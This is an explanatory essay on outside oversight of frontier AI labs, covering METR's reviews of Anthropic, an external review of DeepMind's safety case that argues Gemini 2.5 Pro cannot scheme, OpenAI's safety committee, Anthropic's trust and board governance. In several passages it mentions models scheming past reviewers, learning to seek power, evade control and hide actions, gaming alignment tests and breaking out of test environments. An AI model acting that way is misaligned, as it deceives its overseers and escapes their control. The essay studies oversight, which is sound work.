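Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's released models could still argue for a single jump with no lasting change in pace. Internal scores for unreleased models made that argument much harder to believe.

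On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's work may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had written before the review came out that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By then the evaluators had spent more than two months talking to Anthropic's researchers, so it's hard to know which side influenced the other.

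### A review of Google DeepMind from outside

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six people who each worked on it about one day a week for three months. They came from a governance programme at Arcadia Impact, from City St George's, University of London, and from SaferAI. DeepMind gave them almost no help. It had published the safety case and clarified the main claim before the project started, and it had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

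DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers don't want. The argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

DeepMind's tests support only the second step. A model that can do severe harm without one of the two abilities could fail every test and still be dangerous.

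The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method engineers developed for checking safety cases. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. The team then separated the argument into claims, reasoning and evidence, and listed possible "defeaters", or reasons a step might not hold. They also made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and argued for the opposite conclusion. In one exercise they applied a formal theory of how far evidence confirms a claim, which made them think harder but didn't produce directly useful results.

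Most of the gaps the reviewers found were basic. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind also hadn't said whether the case covered just the model or also the tools and memory a developer might attach to it. The case applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant DeepMind's researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell how long the conclusion would remain valid, or whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release the model.

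The reviewers then looked for evidence against the first step in DeepMind's case, which was that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm. They found two accidents in which it hadn't prevented such harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, not stealth.

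The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. The reviewers cite CrowdStrike losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, while Knight Capital's losses fall below their own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that a scheming model, unlike a careless engineer, would have to hide its intentions. But a model that needs to get only one bad change past a reviewer probably doesn't need to be as stealthy as the best human spies.

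The reviewers found that DeepMind supported its assumption about human employees with a short passage arguing from past experience, which they called an "intuitive analogy". This may be a blind spot, since engineers who think about danger in terms of a deceptive AI could easily forget how much damage an ordinary mistake can do. It might also just be a gap in a research paper. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly, which made it much easier to criticise. They didn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

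The paper recommends that reviewers do their own analysis of how a system could cause harm, compare it with the developer's, and examine the differences. Reviewers have good reason to do their analysis before reading the developer's, because people tend to judge new facts by whether they fit an opinion they already hold, as the earlier experiments with job candidates found. A reviewer who starts with a lab's list of dangers may spend a month checking those and never think of one the lab missed.

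A lab could first give the reviewer a plain description of the model, who will use it and which systems it can reach. Before opening the risk report, the reviewer would write and date a list of the main dangers and the evidence that would rule out each one. If the lab's biologists had tested the model only with trained scientists, a reviewer who had already listed a trial with beginners would notice at once that it was missing.

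The DeepMind team didn't follow quite this order, because its members read the safety case before drawing up their own list. Reading it separately stopped them from influencing one another at first, but didn't protect them from DeepMind's framing. The evaluators in METR's October review were more exposed to a lab's framing, since they had only Anthropic's report to work from. Starting independently also takes time, and it can't help much if the reviewer would draw up the same list as the lab's staff.

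### Why agreement is hard to interpret

METR's five verdicts agree with Anthropic's, but METR increasingly relied on something other than the company's argument.

| Review | METR's view of the risk | METR's view of Anthropic's argument | What else METR relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2025**, sabotage | Low | Good enough, with some weak steps | Non-public details and experience with earlier models |
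| **March 2026**, sabotage | Very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims were weak | Weeks of public use without a major incident |
| **May 2026**, automated research | Very low | Inadequate | Its own tests and the lack of public reports of automation |
| **October 2026**, misalignment | Low, as a best guess | Inadequate for ruling out misalignment | The models' limited abilities |
| **November 2026**, automated research | Low, though the models may have crossed a warning threshold | Understated how much research had sped up | Internal data and interviews |

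The simplest explanation is that Anthropic was right about the risk. If a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a lab can make a poor argument that the model is safe and still be correct. The absence of a catastrophe so far fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence about whether the chance of one was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

METR might also have agreed because its staff share Anthropic's assumptions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that METR works in a building that also hosts some lab staff. People in that position could be good at spotting a weak survey and still share the lab's sense of which dangers are realistic.

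Suppose a reviewer accepts 95% of correct risk assessments (all the numbers here are invented). If the reviewer is independent and would accept half of the wrong ones, acceptance should raise someone's confidence in an assessment from 50% to about 66%. If the reviewer shares the lab's assumptions and would accept 90% of the wrong ones, acceptance should raise it only to about 51%. Many acceptances from this second reviewer wouldn't help much either, because the reviewer could be making the same mistake every time.

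METR's evaluators questioned whether a model would write down its bad intentions, whether staff could judge their own productivity, and whether full automation was the right thing to measure. They would have been unlikely to raise these points if they had absorbed all of Anthropic's assumptions, but they might still share the deeper ones, such as which catastrophes are worth writing a report about.

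Outsiders seem to have been less worried than lab staff about the speed of research. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Staff at the labs had been warning that things were moving quickly. The outsiders corrected their view because they got access to the insiders' evidence.

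METR's reviews were also limited to misalignment and automated research. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. The gap affected protection against known chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic changed its earlier assessment of that risk as a result. METR wasn't reviewing that risk, so its reviews provide little evidence about whether an outside reviewer would have caught the gap sooner.

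### Are there claims to audit yet?

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, thinks much of the discussion about auditing AI companies has come too early. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them. No company's public claims cover all the important questions.

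An auditor of a risk report has no well-known rules for deciding whether a risk is "low", unlike a financial auditor, who has such rules for comparing a company's accounts with invoices and bank statements. Unless the company has tied "low" to a number, two people can agree on the word while one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000.

Cotra would prefer outside evaluators to behave more like scientists. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for many kinds of evidence, and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists with different backgrounds and less to gain from speed could join the debate. Readers could also see which evaluators were doing good work and which were too friendly to the companies.

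The reviews so far mostly support this argument. The DeepMind team had to invent a definition of severe harm before it could assess whether the model might cause any. Anthropic's threshold for faster research at least includes a number, but METR and the company were still unsure whether the models had crossed it. Some claims, however, were precise enough to check. METR could see that a missing answer did not mean "no", and the DeepMind reviewers could find accidents that contradicted a stated assumption. Audits can catch errors like these now, while researchers work on the harder question of how to measure the risk.

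It may be difficult for evaluators to publish as much as Cotra wants. Cotra thought METR had come fairly close in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, where a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as Cotra could. Six weeks later, METR published its study of acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR said readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers can still examine the benchmark analysis, but its estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how difficult they assume the tasks are.

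## What powers do outside directors and trustees hold?

METR could tell Anthropic that an argument was weak, but it couldn't hold back a model while the company fixed the argument. Few outsiders have such formal power over an AI lab. At OpenAI they sit on the board of the nonprofit foundation, and at Anthropic they are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company directors the trust chooses.

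### OpenAI's safety committee

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. It appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them at any time. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the Safety and Security Committee would stay with the nonprofit. It also agreed that the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security issues.

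Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Sam Altman gave up his seat in September 2024. The remaining members were Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026.

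OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the committee review management's decisions and demand reports and information. Kolter isn't a director of the company itself, but the 2025 agreement lets him observe all its board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive. This is good access for a part-time overseer, but the committee still relies on OpenAI's staff to choose the tests, run them and explain the results.

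Under the same agreement, the committee can require stronger safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a TechCrunch story republished in Ukrainian, describes the committee as having the final say on new models. In OpenAI's written procedure, company leaders decide and the committee oversees them. Both accounts can be true if the committee steps in only when it disagrees.

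The committee is not publicly known to have delayed or stopped a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a delay until the company met certain conditions, but he wouldn't say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI released Astra, the first model it had rated Critical, in September 2026, so the committee evidently didn't block it, though it may have demanded changes first. After OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environments, TechCrunch asked the company what Kolter thought of its approach to safety, and got no reply. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee privately secures changes or never objects.

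The committee's powers also depend partly on an agreement that OpenAI could try to renegotiate. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, it wouldn't be surprising for the company to ask the attorneys general to change the terms.

### Why Paul Christiano joined

Christiano (2026) explained his decision in a short essay, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, on the day OpenAI announced that he was joining its board. He wrote that AI might soon be able to do AI research without people. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, who could make further improvements. He thought algorithms could improve more within six months of full automation than they had in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. His forecast for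 when full automation would arrive ranged from several months to several years.

He also worried about how companies train AI agents. They reward a model for completing tasks, which could teach it to seek power, evade human control and hide its actions if doing so earns more reward. Christiano thought recent incidents made this more than a theoretical possibility. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. They imply that he expected the annual risk to rise, to an average of about 6% in the second and third years.

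Christiano didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and because the committee needed expertise. He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He asked people to judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders could verify, so a well-known critic joining the board would not count.

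Two months later he was more alarmed. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying of AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." His new estimate of about 10% is more than twice his earlier one, though the two may not measure exactly the same thing. A director can evidently speak bluntly about the industry in public, even if the committee's deliberations stay secret.

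Christiano is a sincere dissenter of the kind that did better than assigned critics in Charlan Nemeth's experiments, but he is much less of an outsider to the field. He helped develop a standard method of training language models while working at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, and served as one of Anthropic's first trustees. He is therefore well placed to find a mistake in a technical argument, but he may share assumptions common among AI safety researchers at several organisations.

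Christiano left Anthropic's trust in 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An article on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026), described him as the center's current head and said he would keep his post at the Commerce Department. If so, he would be helping to oversee a company whose models his own office tests. But the claim that he kept the post is unconfirmed. The article gives no source for it, and neither Christiano's statement nor the TechCrunch story, which describes his career, mentions a government job.

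### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic's trustees don't run the company or sit on its board. They influence it in several steps:

1. The existing trustees elect new ones for one-year terms, after consulting Anthropic.
2. The trust holds a special share, called Class T. It pays nothing and gives no vote on ordinary shareholder business.
3. With this share, the trustees elect four of the seven directors, and can remove them.
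4. The directors oversee the chief executive and the other managers, who decide how to build and release Claude.

The trust acquired this power gradually. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. In April 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now formed a majority. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston quotes the announcement in a review of the trust's actual influence.

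That majority didn't last long among the people actually serving. Jay Kreps, a software executive the trust had chosen, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the LessWrong user loops (2026).

| Seats | Who filled them before the share sale | Directors in early October 2026 | Who fills them after the share sale |
|---|---|---|---|
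| **Two** | Holders of common stock | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei | Normally the co-founders |
| **One** | Investors holding preferred stock | Yasmin Razavi | Normally the co-founders |
| **Four** | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy | The trust |

The last column assumes that the board still has seven seats. Anthropic stated in its October filing that the trust's directors would make up a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, a term that counts empty seats as well as filled ones.

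The vacancy mattered because, under the rules in force that October, the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie in favour of release. With the fourth seat filled, the trust's directors would have won by four to three.

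A vote to dismiss Amodei would have gone differently, because he would presumably have had a conflict of interest. But a tied motion normally fails, so three directors still couldn't have removed him by themselves. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat. Nobody has publicly explained why they left it open for so long.

All this assumes the four directors would vote together, but they don't have to. Trustees choose directors but don't tell them how to vote. Hastings co-founded Netflix and Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, so both are used to forming their own opinions of a management team.

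### Who the trustees are

Four of the trust's five seats were filled in late October. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive.

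Anthropic wanted trustees with a wider range of expertise. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Unlike Christiano, none of the four trustees serving in October had made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz judged, after a close reading of the company's share filing, that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

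This may be less of a weakness than it sounds, because people from economics, physics and global health probably make different mistakes from Anthropic's researchers, and a group can more easily catch mistakes that its members don't share. Bernanke has seen how banks' risk models failed in a crisis. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology, often by checking technical claims in fields outside their own. But the trustees will struggle to question a lab's tests unless somebody explains the methods to them, and for now Anthropic's staff do most of the explaining. A technical adviser who answered only to the trustees could help.

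The trustees' public comments on Stubbs's appointment reveal little about how they judge risk. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) reports that Shah praised Stubbs's experience leading large scientific projects. Stubbs said that he used AI in his research every day and that "as a grandfather" he wanted to help ensure that it benefits humanity in the long term. Neither man mentioned a particular danger or an Anthropic decision that he would examine. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, came closest to describing a challenger when she said that Stubbs had followed the evidence even when it went against the prevailing view in his field.

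### What could dissolve or weaken the trust?

Critics have long suspected that Anthropic's shareholders could get rid of the trust if it became a nuisance. The main complaint in an early essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, was that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it under terms the company hadn't published. In June 2026, Fortune reported on an academic paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, but noted that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust.

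When loops searched Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company's shares and their votes, they found no power to abolish the trust without its consent. Shareholders could turn the trust's share into an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. Any such power therefore had to be in the trust's own agreement, which was still secret. Another unpublished contract might have restricted which directors the trust could pick.

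On October 22, a Wall Street Journal article, which Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), called Anthropic's trust opaque and reported that it could block important decisions under undisclosed rules. Four days later, Anthropic released the trust agreement and a founders' agreement with its share filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

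If that reading is right, founders and employees can override the trustees who are supposed to check their judgement. There is a reasonable case for some kind of override, because trustees choose their own successors and could otherwise run the company badly for years before anyone could replace them. Outside investors might be a worse choice to hold that power, since they have a stronger interest in growth and know less about the models, but founders and employees are the most likely to share a blind spot.

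### What the share sale changed

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Its filing set out five classes of stock, which mostly separate ownership from control.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | The public, the founders and other investors | General shareholder business, with at most 49.9% of the votes |
| **F** (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General shareholder business, with 50.1% of the votes, including the directors the trust doesn't choose |
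| **T** (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only the election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| **E** | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters |
| **N** | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The founders gained the most. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. But Class F stock gives them just over half of the general vote, and they would keep that voting share even if they gave away 98% of their shares or more stock were sold to the public. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders lose their Class F voting share once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave.

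Investors no longer elect a director separately. Even if all public shareholders vote the same way, they now can't win a contested vote unless the founders are divided. Large funds that own shares in most public companies sometimes vote against directors over poor risk management, but at Anthropic such votes would be little more than a protest.

Class T has no expiry date, so the trust formally kept its power to choose most of the board. Its position relative to the founders is less clear. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic while their special share lasts, and the trust to take over once enough of them have gone. Employees may decide a serious conflict before then. Rijo reports that they lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. A doubter who leaves for a rival lab therefore also gives up a vote on the trust's future.

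Anthropic revised the filing before the sale. On November 3, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covered a version that added third-quarter results and new text about AI safety.

### The trust and the August risk report

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust can ask for an external review of a risk report but didn't do so for the August 2026 report. He recommended that it ask for one next time. His account dates from the report's release, so the trust could have requested a review later.

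METR reviewed two sections of the report anyway, under its own arrangements with Anthropic. The trust may have seen no need to request a review that was already likely.

But METR didn't cover chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic had overlooked a gap in one of its filters for eleven months. A trustee wouldn't have needed technical knowledge to ask why nobody had caught it, or to want a second opinion on whether there were other gaps. This may be the easiest of the trust's known powers to use, since it doesn't require dismissing anyone or delaying a release.

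### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these three developers is known to have a body like OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. Google DeepMind's safety councils are internal. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended without one in 2021. Its parent company, Alphabet, has outside directors, but they oversee everything from advertising to self-driving cars. Alphabet's two founders also control a majority of the votes that elect those directors.

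Meta's shareholders have even less influence, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. The company has an Oversight Board of outsiders who can make binding decisions, but only about whether particular posts stay on its platforms. The board can order Meta to restore a deleted photograph, for example, but has no authority over the release of an AI model. It is still a useful precedent, because a large technology company has agreed to let outsiders overrule it on individual cases.

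Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, a remark that Mowshowitz criticises. A company without a safety department could still have outside overseers, but they would have nobody in particular to question about safety.

### Choosing directors and stopping a release

If an outsider learned of a serious flaw in a model's safety tests two days before its planned release, Kolter's committee could order OpenAI to wait. Anthropic's trustees have no authority to order a delay at their company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the share filing explicitly denies them control over daily management and strategy.

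The trustees could call the directors they elected and try to persuade them. If that failed, they could replace those directors with people who agreed with them, and the new majority could then dismiss the chief executive or tell him to stop the release. This would be an extreme response to one faulty test, and the model would probably be released before they had finished. They might also hear about the problem too late, because Anthropic normally sends them its risk report after the chief executive has decided what to do.

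The trustees get advance notice of a few actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice, loops presumes, gives them time to act through their directors. The Wall Street Journal may have meant this when it referred to blocking decisions, since advance notice combined with control of the board can work much like a veto.

One advantage of the power to choose directors is that it also covers dangers nobody has thought of yet. A committee that approves releases may never see a risk that arises earlier, such as during training or internal use. Trustees who have lost confidence in how a company assesses risk can still change who is in charge. OpenAI's nonprofit board tried this in 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman.

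Anthropic's trust has a direct vote on risk in only one known situation, when a risk report relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models create similar dangers anyway. Anthropic's managers write the report, so they largely determine whether it relies on that argument. If they conclude that the model is safe enough by itself, they can release it without the trust's approval.

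## What keeps outside directors from using their powers?

To stop a release over a faulty safety test, outside directors must first learn that the test was faulty, but most of their information about a company comes from the managers they oversee. They must then decide that the fault is serious enough to oppose management over. The ordinary conditions of a director's job make both steps harder.

### Part-time overseers

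Directors of American public companies report spending roughly 250 hours a year on each board, about an eighth of a full-time job, according to surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors. Accounts, executive pay and acquisitions take up much of that time. A director could spend two days on Anthropic's August risk report without seeing the raw data behind it.

Managers usually draft the agenda and write the papers for a board meeting. A director can add an item, but only after hearing about the problem from somebody. Before the Challenger launch, Lawrence Mulloy considered the matter of the seals settled, so he didn't raise it with his superior. An executive who considers a test result settled has little reason to put it on the agenda.

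Outside directors rarely have staff of their own to look for what the board's papers leave out. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that they depend on executives for information, and executives may tell the board only what they think it wants to hear. Even honest executives will leave a risk out of the papers if they share an assumption that hides it from them.

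Directors also owe the company confidentiality, so they normally can't show a puzzling result to an expert they trust, or tell the public why they are worried, without the company's agreement. Executives know this, so they can ignore a director's objection without much fear of embarrassment.

A board's strongest powers are too drastic for most disagreements. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) quotes the business professor Joseph Bower, who thought that formally voting down a chief executive is "tantamount to firing the CEO". A director who sees a one-in-five chance that a safety test is flawed may not want to go that far, and has only one vote anyway. Directors therefore rely mostly on persuasion, which is hard when the executives know more than they do.

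### Why a stricter board can know less

In a 2007 *Journal of Finance* paper, Adams and Ferreira modeled mathematically what a chief executive chooses to tell the board, which both advises him and checks his decisions. Sharing what he knows gets him better advice, but it also helps the board overrule him. An independent board is more willing to overrule him, so he may tell it less.

The model works as follows:

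1. The company has to choose one project from many, and the chief executive may be the only person who knows which ones are worth investigating.
2. He tells the board or keeps quiet.
3. If the directors know where to look, they discover which project is best. Otherwise they learn nothing useful.
4. The board decides how hard to try to take over the decision.
5. If it fails, the chief executive chooses, using whatever advice the board has given him.

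His favourite project differs from the best one by an amount g, and he places a value b on staying in control. The board's independence, I, runs from 0 to 1. Before the board advises him, his uncertainty about the best project has a variance of 1/12. Advice from an informed board lowers the variance to s, but not to zero, because the directors know he is biased and keep their advice vague to steer him.

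An informed board takes control with probability I(s + g²), and an uninformed one with probability I × g². Sharing information therefore raises his chance of losing control by I × s. He shares it only if

1/12 − s ≥ I × s × (b − s)

The left side is his gain from better advice. The right side is the extra chance of losing control times what he would lose, which is b minus a small benefit from having a better-informed board decide. Only the right side grows with the board's independence, I, so if he cares enough about control, he stops sharing information once the board is too independent.

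Suppose g is 0.05 and b is 10 (both invented). Then s is about 0.016, and he shares what he knows only if I is below about 0.42. The table compares two boards when nobody else has the information, and its last column gives the average squared distance between the chosen project and the best one.

| Board's independence | Does the chief executive share? | Chance that the board takes control | Average loss from choosing the wrong project |
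|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Yes | 0.74% | 0.018 |
| 1 | No | 0.25% | 0.086 |

The chances are small only because of the numbers chosen, but the comparison is still useful. The friendlier board intervenes about three times as often because it knows enough to see when it should, and the company makes a much better choice.

Independence doesn't always backfire. In this example, a chief executive who values control at less than about 4.2 would be open even with a fully independent board. Openness also depends on how useful the directors' advice is. If they have nothing useful to offer, the left side is zero, and a chief executive who values control tells an independent board nothing. An AI lab might therefore tell more to directors who understand its research, and find it easier to explain to them.

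A board can avoid the problem if it has another source of information, because it then depends less on what the chief executive tells it. A company can also have one group advise the chief executive and give a different group the power to overrule him, as companies in some European countries do.

Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that it would be hard to test how much managers tell their boards. They also assume that the chief executive knows exactly what he is hiding, but an AI lab's executives can't tell even a friendly board about a danger they have overlooked.

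### What studies of companies and banks have found

In 1998, Dan Dalton and colleagues combined 54 studies of board composition and found almost no relationship between a board's makeup and the company's financial performance. Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black reached a similar result in 2002 with data on 934 large American companies. They found that companies that had been doing badly tended to add independent directors, but saw no sign that this helped.

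The first half of that finding makes the second half hard to interpret. Suppose struggling companies appoint independent directors, who then improve matters slightly. Someone who compares companies in a single year will still find many independent directors at weak companies, and may conclude that these directors are useless or harmful. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach's survey of research on boards focuses on this problem of reverse causation, in which a company's situation affects who joins its board and the board then affects the company.

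Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas partly avoided the problem in a 2010 study by looking at companies that had to add outside directors under new American rules. They estimated how easily outsiders could learn about each company from measures such as the number of financial analysts following it. Performance improved at companies that were easy to learn about and got worse at those that were hard to learn about. A frontier AI lab probably belongs in the second group, since even its own specialists struggle to measure its risks.

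Banks are a closer comparison to AI labs in one way, because their failures also hurt people who don't own them. David Erkens, Mingyi Hung and Pedro Matos studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse share returns during the 2007–2008 crisis, partly because those boards raised more capital. Doing so cost existing shareholders money but protected the firms' lenders, and it may have been good for everyone else too.

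The evidence for strong risk management inside banks is more encouraging. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored about 70 large American banking groups on the standing of their chief risk officer and on how experienced and active their risk committee was. Groups that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. Vincent Aebi and colleagues (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive. Conventional measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results.

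A bank's general caution could also explain some of this, since a cautious bank may be more likely both to give its risk officer authority and to avoid bad loans. But together with the study of the new American rules, this finding suggests that how directors get their information matters at least as much as how many of them are independent.

### What OpenAI's directors said they didn't know

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner. None of them held shares in OpenAI.

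Toner gave the fullest account of the directors' complaints about Altman in a 2024 interview, which appears in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said he hadn't told the board before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and that she learned about it on Twitter. She said he also hadn't told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't judge how well those processes worked.

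The last complaint matters most for judging risk, but the first shows how directors can get used to being uninformed. At a trial in May 2026 over Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner testified that she wasn't surprised that nobody had told her about ChatGPT beforehand: "I was used to the board not being very informed" (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). The directors seem to have accepted a warning sign as normal, somewhat as NASA's engineers did.

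Employees supplied much of the information that finally led the directors to act. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before he helped remove Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He wrote the board a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying". In October 2023, two executives began telling the directors about their own experiences and sent supporting screenshots and documents. Toner said they hadn't felt comfortable doing so earlier.

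### How the board's decision came undone

The four directors who wanted Altman gone warned almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them. On Friday, November 17, they dismissed him and removed Brockman as chairman, and Brockman then resigned. The directors said in their statement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

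On Sunday night, Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, said it was hiring both men to run a new research group. On Monday, about 700 employees threatened to leave (Fortune, 2023). The directors had the legal authority to choose a chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for that person. On November 21, four days after the dismissal, they agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat.

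The former directors and OpenAI explain the staff's reaction differently. Toner said that employees had heard they could either have Altman back or watch the company collapse. She said some were about to make a lot of money by selling shares, and others feared that he would retaliate against them. Sutskever, who also signed the employees' letter, later testified that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the crisis, pointed out that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. Many of them may have thought he was a good leader, and the board had shown them nothing to change their minds.

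The directors' secrecy gave them a chance to act, but it also left them with no allies ready and no inquiry to cite. They might have tried smaller steps first, such as hiring their own experts to check the safety processes. Toner says they had been working on better structures for some time. But a director who already distrusts the chief executive may doubt that he will cooperate with smaller steps.

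### What the law firm concluded

Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Taylor joined D'Angelo on the new board. Taylor and Summers made up the committee that chose the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people.

In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal. WilmerHale found that the old board had dismissed him because trust between them had broken down, not because of worries about product safety, security or the pace of development. It concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and hadn't expected to destabilise the company.

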